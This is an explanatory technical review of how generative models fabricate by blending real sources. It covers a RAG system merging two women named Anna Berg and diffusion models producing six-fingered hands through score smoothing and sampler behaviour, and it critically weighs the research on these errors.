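# Fabrication by blending sources in generative models and retrieval-augmented systems

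## What does it mean for an output to fall between two sources?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text or sound after training on a large collection of examples. It sometimes produces a *blended output*, which combines content from two or more real sources into something none of them contains. Examples include a lifelike hand with six fingers and a short biography that mixes up two women who share a name. Many blended outputs are harmless, and some are what the user wanted. A blended output is a *fabrication* when it is either false or impossible given how the real data arise, and the model presents it like any other output.

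Researchers usually classify such errors as "hallucination", which is a wider category. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also includes outright inventions, such as an answer claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A blend differs in that it incorrectly combines real material.

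### How the models produce an output

Suppose a process, such as people photographing hands, produces images, and let q(x) be the probability density of an image x under that process. Nobody can write q down, and the developer has only a finite sample from it, the training set. Training adjusts the model until its distribution resembles q, and generating an image means drawing a sample from the model's distribution. Problems arise when the model assigns some probability to images that have practically none under q.

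Real data cluster in regions of high probability density called *modes*, such as images of five-fingered hands in one pose. The *support* is the set of outputs that q can produce with non-negligible probability. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a toy distribution of three narrow bell curves on the number line, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each bell is a mode. The number 1.5 lies ten standard deviations from the two nearest centres, and the density there is about 10⁻²¹, against roughly 2.7 at the peaks. A bell curve never reaches zero, so strictly speaking the support is the whole line, but no realistic training set will contain 1.5.

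Most current image generators are *diffusion models*. In training, the program takes a real image x₀ and adds random noise over many steps, often a thousand, until only noise remains. A single formula gives the result after t steps:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A neural network learns to estimate z from x_t and t. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and removes part of the estimated noise until it reaches step zero. Rearranging the formula turns each noise estimate into a guess at the finished image, x̂₀, which researchers can watch as it settles.

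Up to a scaling factor, the estimated noise is also the *score function*, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. It is like an arrow at every point, aimed towards more probable images. Between two modes, the arrows switch from pointing towards one to pointing towards the other, and a sample that lands near the switch can stay between the modes if the network has learned the arrows badly.

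Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, and repeats. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, adds a store of documents. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a retriever maps the question and the stored passages into a shared vector space and fetches a fixed number of the most relevant passages. The language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages. This version retrieves only once, while newer "agentic" systems let the language model decide when to search again and with what query. Both designs place several passages side by side in the model's input, and passages that are all close to the question may not concern the same person.

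An invented example shows the risk. A user asks a RAG system about Anna Berg, and the retriever returns two passages about two different women:

- Passage A: Anna Berg, chemist, born in Oslo in 1931.
- Passage B: Anna Berg, rower, national title in 1984.

The system answers: "Anna Berg, a chemist born in Oslo in 1931, won a national rowing title in 1984." Every detail has a source, and no such person exists in either passage. (A careful reader might notice that she would have been about 53 when she won, which is odd for a rowing champion but hardly proof of an error.)

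### Three meanings of "between"

"Between" has at least three meanings when applied to outputs such as the six-fingered hand and the rowing chemist. Evidence that an output lies between two real things in one sense does not automatically show that it does so in another.

In the simplest sense, an output falls between two sources when it is their weighted average. An image is a list of numbers, so two images x and y have a weighted average θx + (1−θ)y, with θ between 0 and 1. Aithal and colleagues define *mode interpolation* as generating a weighted average, in input space, of two samples from the support, where that average falls outside the support. On the number line, 1.5 fits this definition exactly. The definition fits photographs much less well, because averaging the pixels of two pictures gives a ghostly "double exposure" that looks nothing like a crisp hand with an extra finger. *Learning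 a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (Zhao and Simoncelli, 2026) illustrates the double exposure with pairs of visual textures.

If there is any averaging, it presumably happens inside the network, where an image becomes a vector of activations. A point midway between two groups of such vectors may correspond to a sharp picture. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on small black-and-white pictures containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and some of the generated pictures contained two of the same shape. They write that the interpolation in this experiment takes place in the representation space, not in the output space. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations from the network's narrowest layer, in which pictures with two squares form a group between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom.

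That plot is suggestive, but Aithal and colleagues go too far in treating it as confirmation. They made it with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, ran t-SNE and seven similar methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies between other corners, but all eight methods lost that information, and their plots made some corners appear to lie between others.

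Later work also conflates the two meanings. *When to Lock Attention* (2026), a paper on video generation, changes the meaning of mode interpolation by restating its definition with the averaging "in the representation space", but keeps the original formula, which is for data samples.

"Halfway between two images" has a definite meaning only within a specified representation. Zhao and Simoncelli took two textures and generated images from parameters halfway between them. An established texture model with 176,640 statistics produced a patchwork, with some areas showing one texture and some the other. Their own model, which uses 512 learned statistics, produced a single uniform texture with intermediate features. An older model produced either result, depending on whether the experimenters averaged its parameters directly or transformed them first.

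A text output falls between Passages A and B by recombining them into ordinary statements, with the subject from one passage and the achievement from the other. No word is halfway between "chemist" and "rower", and no sentence is the numerical average of the two passages. Inside a language model, however, every token becomes a vector called an embedding, and researchers can average two embeddings. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave averaged embeddings to pretrained language models and found that the models treated them as meaningful, with a meaning distinct from that of either token. The experimenters supplied these averages, so the result does not establish that a model forms them on its own when it answers a question about Anna Berg.

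Using one word for all three is therefore an analogy that experiments have to test. Results on textures and squares cannot settle whether it holds for a language model. One test would be whether the model's internal state, as it writes the merged sentence, lies measurably between its states for the chemist and for the rower.

### The convex-hull objection

Balestriero and colleagues raise a more basic objection to talk of interpolation. They count a new sample as interpolation if it falls inside the *convex hull* of the training data and as extrapolation if it falls outside, and they argue that above about 100 dimensions new samples almost never fall inside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It includes every weighted average of any number of the points.

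This rests on an older theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about 10¹³ points, and a 64-by-64 greyscale picture has 4,096 dimensions. Photographs do not fill a ball uniformly, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked real datasets, in pixels and in the 512-dimensional representation of a trained image classifier. When they kept 10 randomly chosen dimensions of that representation, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, fell inside the training hull. The share was 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

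Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts these facts but disputes what they imply. Two neurons might each respond most strongly at a different position along a line. A stimulus midway between two training stimuli is between them on that line. But when one neuron's activity is plotted against the other's, the stimuli trace a curve that bows away from the straight segment joining the two training points, so the midway stimulus falls outside the hull. The hull test can therefore fail to detect that a stimulus lies between two others when the data lie on a curved surface. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128-neuron final layers of small image classifiers and found that eight numbers, or even four, preserved their accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull. Even there,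 hull membership predicted performance poorly, and closeness to training examples predicted it better.

The disagreement is mostly about which space counts, and the experiments on both sides concern samples of real data, not the output of generators. The objection is therefore weaker against blended outputs than it first appears. A weighted average of two training images lies inside the hull by construction, so a generator that produced one would be placing its output where new real samples almost never fall. The objection does rule out inferring that an image must be an average of training images because it is new. It is also a reason for caution about toy distributions in one or two dimensions, where a sample can easily land on a straight line between modes.

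Whether an output lies inside the hull of the training data also doesn't determine whether it is correct. The number 1.5 is an error even though it lies inside the hull of the three-bell data, while a flawless new photograph of a hand almost certainly lies outside the hull of any training set.

### When a blend is an error

For images the formal criterion uses density instead of geometry. Aithal and colleagues define the hallucination set as

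H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) < ε}

where ε is zero or vanishingly small, and everything outside this set belongs to the support. (Taken literally, ε = 0 would leave the set empty, since no density is below zero. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, write q(x) ≤ ε, which repairs this.) For distributions that never reach zero, such as the three bells, Bhosale and colleagues speak of an "effective support" and cut it off six standard deviations from each centre. For the bell centred at 1 the cut-off falls at 1.3, so 1.5 is an error and 1.2 is not.

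Bhosale and colleagues then divide the remaining outputs in two. An output is *memorized* if it lies within a small distance of some training example, and *generalized* if it is acceptable and lies farther away. A novel output, including a blend, can therefore be valid. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* that interpolating between two skin tones yields a good hand, whereas interpolating between finger positions may yield the wrong number of fingers. The criterion is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows q for them. Outside toy data, researchers have to use a rule or a human judgement instead, such as counting the fingers.

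The corresponding test for text is whether any single source, read correctly, supports the combined statement. A statement that fails this test is suspect but not necessarily wrong, because some questions need several sources. If a third invented passage stated that Oslo is the capital of Norway, a system could validly answer that the chemist Anna Berg was born in Norway's capital, although no passage contains that statement. The two facts are validly linked because they concern the same city. The rowing sentence depends on the two women being the same person, which neither passage supports. An answer that mentioned both women but treated them as different people would combine the same two passages without error.

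This textual test differs from H_ε. A sentence about a chemist who won a sporting title is ordinary English, and a distribution over plausible text might give it as much probability as many true sentences. Its fault is that it doesn't match the passages or the world. Huang and colleagues distinguish *faithfulness* errors, which depart from the material the model received, from *factuality* errors, which conflict with verifiable facts. The rowing sentence is unfaithful when a RAG system writes it from Passages A and B. If a language model produced it from memory, with no passages, only the factual standard would apply.

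Blends of this kind can also pass a fact-by-fact check. "Anna Berg was born in Oslo in 1931" matches Passage A, and "Anna Berg won a national title in 1984" matches Passage B. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) documents the same pattern in real model output, where individually verifiable facts combine into a false paragraph because a name is ambiguous.

### Confidence on the outside and on the inside

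People often describe fabrications as confident, which can mean two different things. *Outward confidence* is a property of the output. It includes the wording, such as the absence of "possibly" or "sources differ", and the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it chose. A token probability measures how well a word continues the text so far, which is only loosely related to whether the finished statement is true. After "Anna Berg, a chemist born in Oslo in 1931, won a national", the word "rowing" could easily receive a high probability simply because Passage B is in the input.

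*Internal signals of uncertainty* are quantities inside the computation that an ordinary user never sees. In a diffusion model, one such signal is *trajectory variance*, which measures how much the provisional picture x̂₀ keeps changing over a chosen range of denoising steps. Aithal and colleagues report that it tends to be higher for hallucinated samples, and they conclude that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate. "Know" is too strong a word for a statistic that somebody has to calculate from the intermediate steps. The instability need not leave any trace in the finished image, where a sixth finger may be as sharp as the other five. Whether a language model's activations contain a comparable signal when it merges two people is a separate empirical question, and the fluency of the resulting sentence is not evidence either way.

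## Why do image generators produce images between their training examples?

The usual explanation of mode interpolation is that the score function flips abruptly between two modes, but a neural network learns the flip as a gradual change, an effect called *score smoothing*. The learned score therefore pushes samples near the middle too weakly, and denoising ends before they reach either mode. This explanation can be checked by hand in one dimension. Experiments on toy distributions support it well, but the evidence that it also explains six-fingered hands is much weaker.

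### Two training points on a line

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, uses a minimal example, a training set containing only the numbers −1 and +1. Chen adds Gaussian noise of variance t and, unlike the formula given earlier, doesn't shrink the original value. At noise level t, the noisy data form two bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation √t. Generation starts at a high t and lowers it to zero.

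The exact score at position x is

s(x) = (x̂(x) − x) / t

where x̂(x) is the best guess at the clean value behind x, a weighted average of −1 and +1. For these two points it simplifies to tanh(x/t). At t = 0.04, x̂ is about −0.99 at x = −0.1 and about +0.99 at x = +0.1, so practically the whole switch happens within that short stretch, and the score goes from about −22 to about +22 across it. With less noise the stretch gets shorter and the jump gets higher. A near-exact version of the score, accurate when t is small, simply replaces x̂ with the sign of x.

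With the near-exact score, every positive x ends at +1 and every negative x ends at −1. A model that followed the exact score of its training set could only reproduce that set, so Chen treats smoothing mainly as a source of creativity.

Chen then replaces the jump with a ramp. A number δ between 0 and 1 determines where the ramp begins:

- s(x) = −(x + 1)/t when x ≤ −(1 − δ)
- s(x) = δx / ((1 − δ)t) when x lies between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ
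- s(x) = (1 − x)/t when x ≥ 1 − δ

Outside the ramp, the score still pulls a sample towards the closer training point. Chen sets δ = κ√t, so the ramp begins κ standard deviations in from each training point, and a small κ means heavy smoothing.

With κ = 1 and t = 0.04, δ is 0.2 and the ramp runs from −0.8 to 0.8. At x = 0.4, the near-exact score is 15, while the ramp gives 2.5, a sixth as much. Chen solves the resulting motion exactly. As t falls, δ shrinks and the ramp widens, and the samples on it spread apart in the same proportion. When t reaches zero, the ramp covers the interval from −1 to +1. A sample with |x| ≤ 1 − δ therefore ends at x/(1 − δ), and any other sample ends on a training point.

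| Position at t = 0.04 | End point with the near-exact score | End point with the ramp (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

We can also use the bell curves to calculate how many samples this affects. (The percentages in this paragraph are calculated from Chen's formulas and don't appear in the paper.) Suppose the ramp takes over at t = 0.04. A sample then ends between the training points if noise has moved it more than κ standard deviations inwards, which happens to about 16% of samples for κ = 1 and about 2.3% for κ = 2. Most of these samples end close to a training point, and very few are even blends of the two. Even with heavy smoothing (κ = 1), only about 0.13% of all samples end in the middle half of the interval, between −0.5 and 0.5.

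### Why a network learns the ramp

Training penalises errors in the score only where noisy training samples fall. At t = 0.04, the point x = 0 is five standard deviations from both training points, so hardly any samples land there, and even a large error in the network's score estimate at that point adds almost nothing to the training loss.

That explains why the network can get away with a ramp, but not why it would learn one. For this Chen turns to *weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, and to two-layer ReLU networks, whose output on a number line consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. A theorem by Savarese and colleagues (2019) shows that penalising the weights of such a network is essentially equivalent to penalising

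R(f) = ∫ |f″(x)| dx

which adds up every change in the slope of the learned function f. The exact score is expensive by this measure, because its slope shoots up at zero and comes straight back down. At t = 0.04 its R is 1,250, against 62.5 for the ramp with δ = 0.2 (both figures are arithmetic).

Chen looks for the function with the smallest R among functions whose error stays below a small threshold ε. For small enough t, the ramp's R is within a factor of 1 + 8√ε of that minimum. With ε = 0.0001, for instance, the ramp's R is at most 8% above the minimum. The proof works only for ε below 0.015, which works out to a κ of about 1.9 or more under Chen's error measure, so it covers the example with κ = 2 but not the one with κ = 1. The 16% in the κ = 1 example is best read as an exaggeration that makes the mechanism easy to see.

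Much as the theory predicts, the small regularised networks that Chen fitted to the two-point score learned functions that closely matched the ramp, and stronger weight decay made the ramp wider.

Weight decay may not be necessary for this interpolation. Chen also trained networks without it on points spaced evenly around a circle, and the generated samples lay on nearly straight lines between neighbouring training points, tracing a polygon. If the true data lie all around the circle, samples between the training points are slightly wrong, but the error shrinks as training points are added. With eight training points on a circle of radius 1, simple geometry puts the middle of each side about 0.08 inside the circle, and with 64 points only about 0.001. Networks trained on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions interpolated in a similar way. All these networks were small and trained on artificial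 data, and Chen calls the set-up "vastly simplified" compared with practice.

### Experiments with bell curves

Chen's exact score is for a finite training set. Aithal and colleagues instead used toy distributions made of bell curves. They knew the true density, so they could compare against the exact score of the bell curves themselves. A model that followed this score would produce new samples from the bell curves and almost nothing between them.

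The researchers trained a small diffusion model on 50,000 points from the three bells centred at 1, 2 and 3, using 1,000 noise steps. They then generated 100 million samples to see the gaps between the bells clearly. Some samples fell in these gaps, where the training data contained no points. These samples were most common near the bells and became rarer with distance, as in Chen's two-point example.

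Models produced fewer blends when they had more training points, in a series from 25,000 to 500,000, or more steps. Blends were also rarer between bells that were farther apart. When the experimenters moved the third bell from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. Chen's formulas explain part of this distance effect. Moving the training points to −2 and +2 and keeping everything else the same (κ = 1, with the ramp starting at t = 0.04) leaves the share of samples ending between them at 16% but cuts the share ending in the middle half of the gap from 0.13% to about 2 in 100 million (arithmetic).

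The next experiment used 25 bells in a square grid and 100,000 training points. Blends appeared between nearest neighbours, along the sides of the grid's cells, but not along the diagonals. Aithal and colleagues also trained on a rotated grid, in which the bells form a diamond. The blends rotated with the grid, and none appeared along the horizontal axis, which now ran along the diagonals of the cells. This is evidence against the pattern being an artefact of a network that handles the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately.

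Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, explain the empty diagonals geometrically. From any point, the squared distances to two opposite corners of a rectangle have the same sum as the squared distances to the other two. A sample therefore can't be closer to both ends of a diagonal than to both of the other corners, so it never gets stuck between just those two ends.

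The evidence so far doesn't show that smoothing causes the blends. Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score against the true one and found that, over the last 20 or so denoising steps, the true score changed abruptly between bells while the learned score changed gradually. When they ran the sampling procedure with the true score in place of the network, the blends disappeared. This is the paper's best evidence that smoothing is the cause, because the swap removed the smoothing and changed nothing else in the procedure.

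Later work takes the opposite approach and makes the learned score steeper. Bhosale and colleagues prove that an overly smooth score lets probability leak outside the support, at an exponential rate that depends on the score's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Their training method, which steepens the score, consistently reduced errors but did not eliminate them. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also attributes the errors to an overly smooth score and proposes correcting the score between modes.

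Smoothing also occurs in a related type of model, the variational diffusion model. Aithal and colleagues trained one on 10,000 points from the grid, and it produced some blends, though considerably fewer.

### The sampling procedure also matters

A trained network supplies only the score. A separate procedure, the *sampler*, uses the score to move a noisy sample. The original sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at each step. DDIM, a popular faster alternative, adds none, so the starting noise determines its path.

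Ashiq and colleagues used the same trained network to draw 100,000 samples from a 25-bell grid with each sampler. They counted a sample as a blend if it lay more than five standard deviations from every bell but within five of a line joining two of them. DDIM produced many more blends than DDPM. DDIM usually skips steps, which makes its path less accurate, but the gap remained when they gave it more steps.

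Ashiq and colleagues attribute these blends to the end of the sampling process. In their account, a sample is first drawn onto the line between its two nearest modes and then moves along that line towards one of them. At the exact midpoint, the pulls of the two modes cancel. This balance is unstable, but a sample very close to the midpoint moves away slowly and can run out of steps before it reaches a mode. DDPM adds fresh noise, which pushes the sample away from the midpoint. To test this explanation, they placed samples on the connecting lines with nine DDIM steps left. Under DDIM, samples that started within about 15% of the line's length from the midpoint failed to reach either mode. DDPM produced fewer blends from the same region, and adding a few DDPM steps to DDIM also reduced blending.

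The paper derives all this with the exact score and concludes that mode interpolation can arise without any smoothing. This is strictly correct but easy to overstate. As the paper notes, the two samplers have identical distributions at each noise level when the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small. At the end of the process, that distribution is the true one, in which the gaps are practically empty. So the trap at the midpoint exists, but almost no samples start inside it. For it to catch a noticeable number of samples, something has to widen it or steer more samples into it, and an error in the learned score is the obvious candidate.

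Ashiq and colleagues' results for an inexact score fit this reading. An error in one direction slows the escape from the midpoint and can even make the midpoint stable, while an error in the other direction speeds it up. Smoothing is an error of the first kind because it flattens the slope that should push samples apart, and the sampler influences how many of the affected samples still escape. The two accounts are therefore compatible.

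### The older problem in GANs and VAEs

Triaridis and colleagues note that researchers had seen mode interpolation in other generative models before anyone studied it in diffusion models. They had mostly studied *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and *variational autoencoders* (VAEs), which learn to compress images and reconstruct them. Both generate an image by feeding random noise through a network in a single pass.

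*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) shows why a generator that turns noise into an image in a single pass can produce images between its training examples. Suppose the real data are only the numbers −2 and +2, and the noise z is uniform between −1 and 1. A neural network is a continuous function, so if some values of z give −2 and others give +2, the values of z in between must give every number from −2 to +2. The same holds for images when the real ones form separate groups with gaps between them. The generator can change its output sharply between groups, so that few samples fall into the gap, or it can avoid the gap by leaving out one of the groups, a failure known as mode dropping. The paper's remedy is to train several generators, each covering its own part of the data.

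*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the share of samples that must fall between modes. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and the gap between two modes is D wide, the noise values that the generator maps into the gap fill a strip at least D/L wide. For Gaussian noise and two equally common modes, such a strip holds at least 38% of the samples when L equals D, and at least about 4% when L is ten times as large (calculated from the strip's width). Each additional mode adds borders, so for a fixed L the share of good samples tends to zero as the number of modes grows.

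With L fixed, a GAN produces more bad samples as the gap widens, whereas the diffusion model that Aithal and colleagues studied produced fewer blends across a wider gap. The GAN theorems are therefore useful as history and illustrate what continuity does, but they don't automatically apply to diffusion models.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, compared the three types of model directly. Their theory shows how demanding the task is for a single pass. To reproduce two equally common bell curves exactly, a generator needs a Lipschitz constant of at least

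σ · exp(d² / 8σ²)

where d is the distance between the centres and σ the standard deviation of each bell. For bells at −10 and +10 with σ = 1, this is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Trained on 50,000 points from these two bells, the VAE put many samples between them. The GAN avoided that but lost parts of the distribution. The diffusion model reproduced both bells and interpolated less than the GAN. On handwritten 3s and 7s it again showed no interpolation, although it got the proportions of the two digits wrong. Salmona and colleagues suggest that diffusion models do better because they run the network many times, so the process as a whole can be extremely steep even though each step is gentle.

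This seems to contradict Aithal and colleagues, who reported two years later that diffusion models do interpolate. The tasks were very similar, with bells 20 standard deviations apart and 50,000 training points in both experiments. The most likely explanation is that the experiments drew different numbers of samples. If one sample in 100,000 were a blend, a set of 100 million would contain a thousand blends, but an ordinary histogram would show none. The networks and noise schedules also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. It does suggest that interpolation on such simple data is rare in diffusion models, whereas it is routine in VAEs.

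### From bell curves to shapes and hands

Errors were far more common when Aithal and colleagues moved on to pictures. Their *Simple Shapes* dataset, the pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons mentioned earlier, has 5,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each shape has its own invisible column, where it appears with probability one half. About 5% of the generated pictures contained a repeated shape, such as one square at the top and another at the bottom.

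These pictures are certainly errors, since the rule that generated the training data excludes them. It is less certain that they are interpolations, because the direct evidence for that is the unreliable t-SNE plot discussed earlier.

Even if the plot were reliable, the mechanism that explains the bell curves so well would still not be defined for the Simple Shapes model without further work. In the bell-curve experiments, the sampler moves a point along the number line, and the point stops between two modes on that line. The Simple Shapes model denoises pixels, and a sample that stopped between two training pictures in pixel space would be a double exposure with two half-strength squares. Aithal and colleagues say that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation instead, but the sampler doesn't move through that representation, and they measured no smoothed score there.

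The same pictures could have other causes. A network might determine each region of an image mostly from nearby pixels, and so draw one square at the top and another at the bottom without tracking the total number. Ashiq and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who identify such a "local generation bias" in image diffusion models. A model with this bias would sometimes draw two squares without any averaging.

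For their test on photographs, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 pictures from a public collection of hands, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. The pictures show 190 people opening and closing their fingers against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The researchers manually labelled a set of generated images to test trajectory variance as a detector. In that set, 88 images showed five fingers and 40 showed too many or too few. Errors made up nearly a third of the set, but it was small and labelled for another purpose, so it is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

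The popular theory that image generators draw bad hands because hands are small or partly hidden in training photographs can't be the whole explanation. Every hand in the experiment was large and in plain view, and the errors still occurred.

We learn much less about interpolation from the hands experiment. Nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so Aithal and colleagues couldn't repeat the control that worked for the bell curves. They argue that extra fingers are "analogous" to the second square in Simple Shapes, and conclude that the fingers demonstrate mode interpolation in real-world data. Yet in their closing discussion they call this a "potential hypothesis", which is the accurate description. The doubts about Simple Shapes also apply to the analogy, and it isn't obvious why anything midway between two five-fingered hands should have eight fingers.

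The account also depends on photographs of hands forming separate modes with gaps between them. Salmona and colleagues say it is an open problem whether natural images do. They note that single-pass generators work well on photographs of faces, which would be surprising under their theory if those photographs formed well-separated groups. People in the Hands dataset were opening and closing their fingers, so there may be no gap between many of the poses, in which case the true score has no jump there for a network to smooth.

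### Larger and latent-space models

Many of today's large generators run the diffusion process on compressed images rather than on pixels. An encoder turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a *latent*, and a decoder turns the latent that diffusion produces back into a picture. The smoothing explanation would be more natural for such a system than for the Hands model, because a sample could stop between two latents just as it stops between two bells, and the decoder might well turn that intermediate latent into a sharp picture with a wrong detail.

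This remains a conjecture. In recent work on video, *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies the definition of mode interpolation to video latents, and *When to Lock Attention* repeats the claim that a smoothed score causes the errors. Applying a definition to a new kind of model is not evidence that the mechanism operates there. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) more cautiously calls mode interpolation an initial hypothesis. Ashiq and colleagues, whose analysis is the most detailed, leave latent diffusion to future work.

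Bhosale and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence so far, because they changed the score and observed the effect on both real-world and synthetic datasets. Errors fell after sharpening, as the smoothing account predicts, but they would also fall if a more accurate score simply improved images in general. Bhosale and colleagues also say that researchers still lack a systematic understanding of such errors in natural images and reliable ways to measure them. A stronger test would be to take a latent-space model that produces six-fingered hands, measure how steeply its score changes between the latents of nearby training images, and check whether the bad hands come from places where the score changes too gradually.

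## When is an in-between image an error and when is it a valid new image?

Score smoothing lets a diffusion model produce impossible images, but without some such imperfection it could produce nothing new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. At each step, the exact score of the training set amounts to a guess at which training image was noised to give the current picture. Each training image gets a probability and pulls the picture towards itself in proportion to that probability. As the picture moves closer to one image, that image's probability rises and its pull gets stronger. Soon one image has nearly all the probability, and denoising ends in a copy of it.

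Whether the new images that an imperfect score produces are valid depends on the data.

### One training set, two verdicts

Take the two training points −1 and +1 from the previous section, and suppose a model generates 0.5. If the data record coin tosses, 0.5 is impossible. If the data can be any number between −1 and +1, and the developer happened to collect the two extremes, 0.5 is a perfectly good new sample. The training set, the network and the output are the same in both cases, and so is any signal that a researcher could read from inside the network. Only the true distribution differs. (A larger training set would help. If 10,000 samples all lay at −1 or +1, the gap itself would be evidence.)

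A blend between neighbouring points can be valid if the true data form one connected line or surface, but a blend across a real gap in the data is an error. In Chen's example of a useful imperfection, the training points lie on a straight line in a higher-dimensional space. The smoothed score spreads samples along the line but still pulls them onto it from every other direction. Stopping early with the exact score also gives outputs that differ from the training data, but these are just training points with noise added.

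Curved surfaces are harder, because a straight line between two points on the surface leaves the surface. The straight line between two cities 1,000 km apart passes about 20 km underground at its midpoint. The depth is about 200 m for cities 100 km apart and 2 m for villages 10 km apart.

Whether an average of two training points is an error depends partly on how widely the true data scatter. Chen's networks placed samples on nearly straight lines between neighbouring training points on a circle. Suppose that the true data scatter around a circle of radius 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. With eight evenly spaced training points, the middle of each line is 7.6 standard deviations from the circle, so a sample there is an error by the cut-off of six that Aithal and colleagues use for bell curves. With 16 points, the middle is only 1.9 standard deviations away, and a sample there is acceptable.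 Both distances are calculated from the geometry of this example.

The set of realistic photographs curves sharply in pixel space, so the average of two photographs can fall outside it. If a finger moves sideways by more than its own width, the average of the before and after photographs shows two faint fingers, even though a real finger could be at any position in between.

### Smoothing the score on purpose

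In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) try to reduce memorisation by smoothing the score more than a network does on its own. One method removes the noise level from the network's input, which spreads the pull over more training images. A stronger method, *temperature smoothing*, changes the training target. In the exact score, a training image's weight is proportional to exp(f), where f falls as the image gets farther from the noisy picture. Zhou and colleagues use exp(f/T) instead at low noise levels, and include only the K nearest training images. If the values of f for two images differ by 10, the closer one has about 22,000 times the weight at T = 1, but 2.7 times the weight at T = 10.

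They tested this on 1,000 photographs of pet cats and 200 of caracals, which are wild cats with long ears. They checked 1,000 generated images and flagged each one as memorised if its pixel distance to the nearest training image was less than 2/3 of its distance to the second nearest. In the table, σ is the noise level, and the temperature rises as σ falls.

| Model | Flagged as memorised, out of 1,000 | Mean ratio |
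|---|---|---|
| Standard | 128 | 0.85 |
| No noise level in the input | 92 | 0.89 |
| T = 1/σ, K = 30 | 11 | 0.94 |
| T = 1/σ, K = 100 | 4 | 0.94 |
| T = 7/σ, K = 10 | 4 | 0.95 |

The large fall from 128 to 4 suggests that smoothing reduces copying. However, the test may miss many copies. It flags only 12.8% of the standard model's images, yet Zhou and colleagues describe that model's behaviour on this dataset as pure memorisation.

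They also conclude from the mean ratios near 0.94 that the generated samples "usually lie between multiple training images". This doesn't follow. If two training points are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the point (0, 0) lies between them and has a ratio of 1, but (0, 50) has the same ratio and is far from both. Television static would be roughly equally far from every cat photograph and would score close to 1, and a flawless photograph of a new cat might too. A real blend can also fail the test. A point 30% of the way from one training image to another has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and counts as memorised unless a third image is closer.

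The paper doesn't rule out these alternatives. Zhou and colleagues give the ratios without absolute distances, a comparison with real photographs kept out of training, or any check that the animals are possible. Static is an unlikely explanation, since they describe recognisable animals in the sample images, but those images may still not lie between training images. A better test would add a generated image's distances to two training images and compare the sum with the distance between those two. The sum equals that distance if the generated image is on the straight line between them, and is larger otherwise.

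The ratio also did not separate the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhou and colleagues therefore generated 100,000 images with each model, searched for near-copies by computer and checked the candidates by eye. Excluding three images that kept recurring, they found 324 near-copies from the standard model and 172 from a temperature-smoothed one, a drop of about half, compared with 97% on the cats.

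### What the smoothing cost

Image quality fell when the smoothing was strong. Zhou and colleagues measured it with FID, a standard score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, FID rose from 6.49 for the standard model to 50.81 for the most heavily smoothed one. With the same temperature and K, it was only 7.96 when they chose neighbours by similarity in a trained classifier's representation instead of in pixels. On photographs of faces, averaging over too many pixel neighbours produced a blurred "average face". As with the distant cities, the neighbours were too far apart for their average to stay on the surface.

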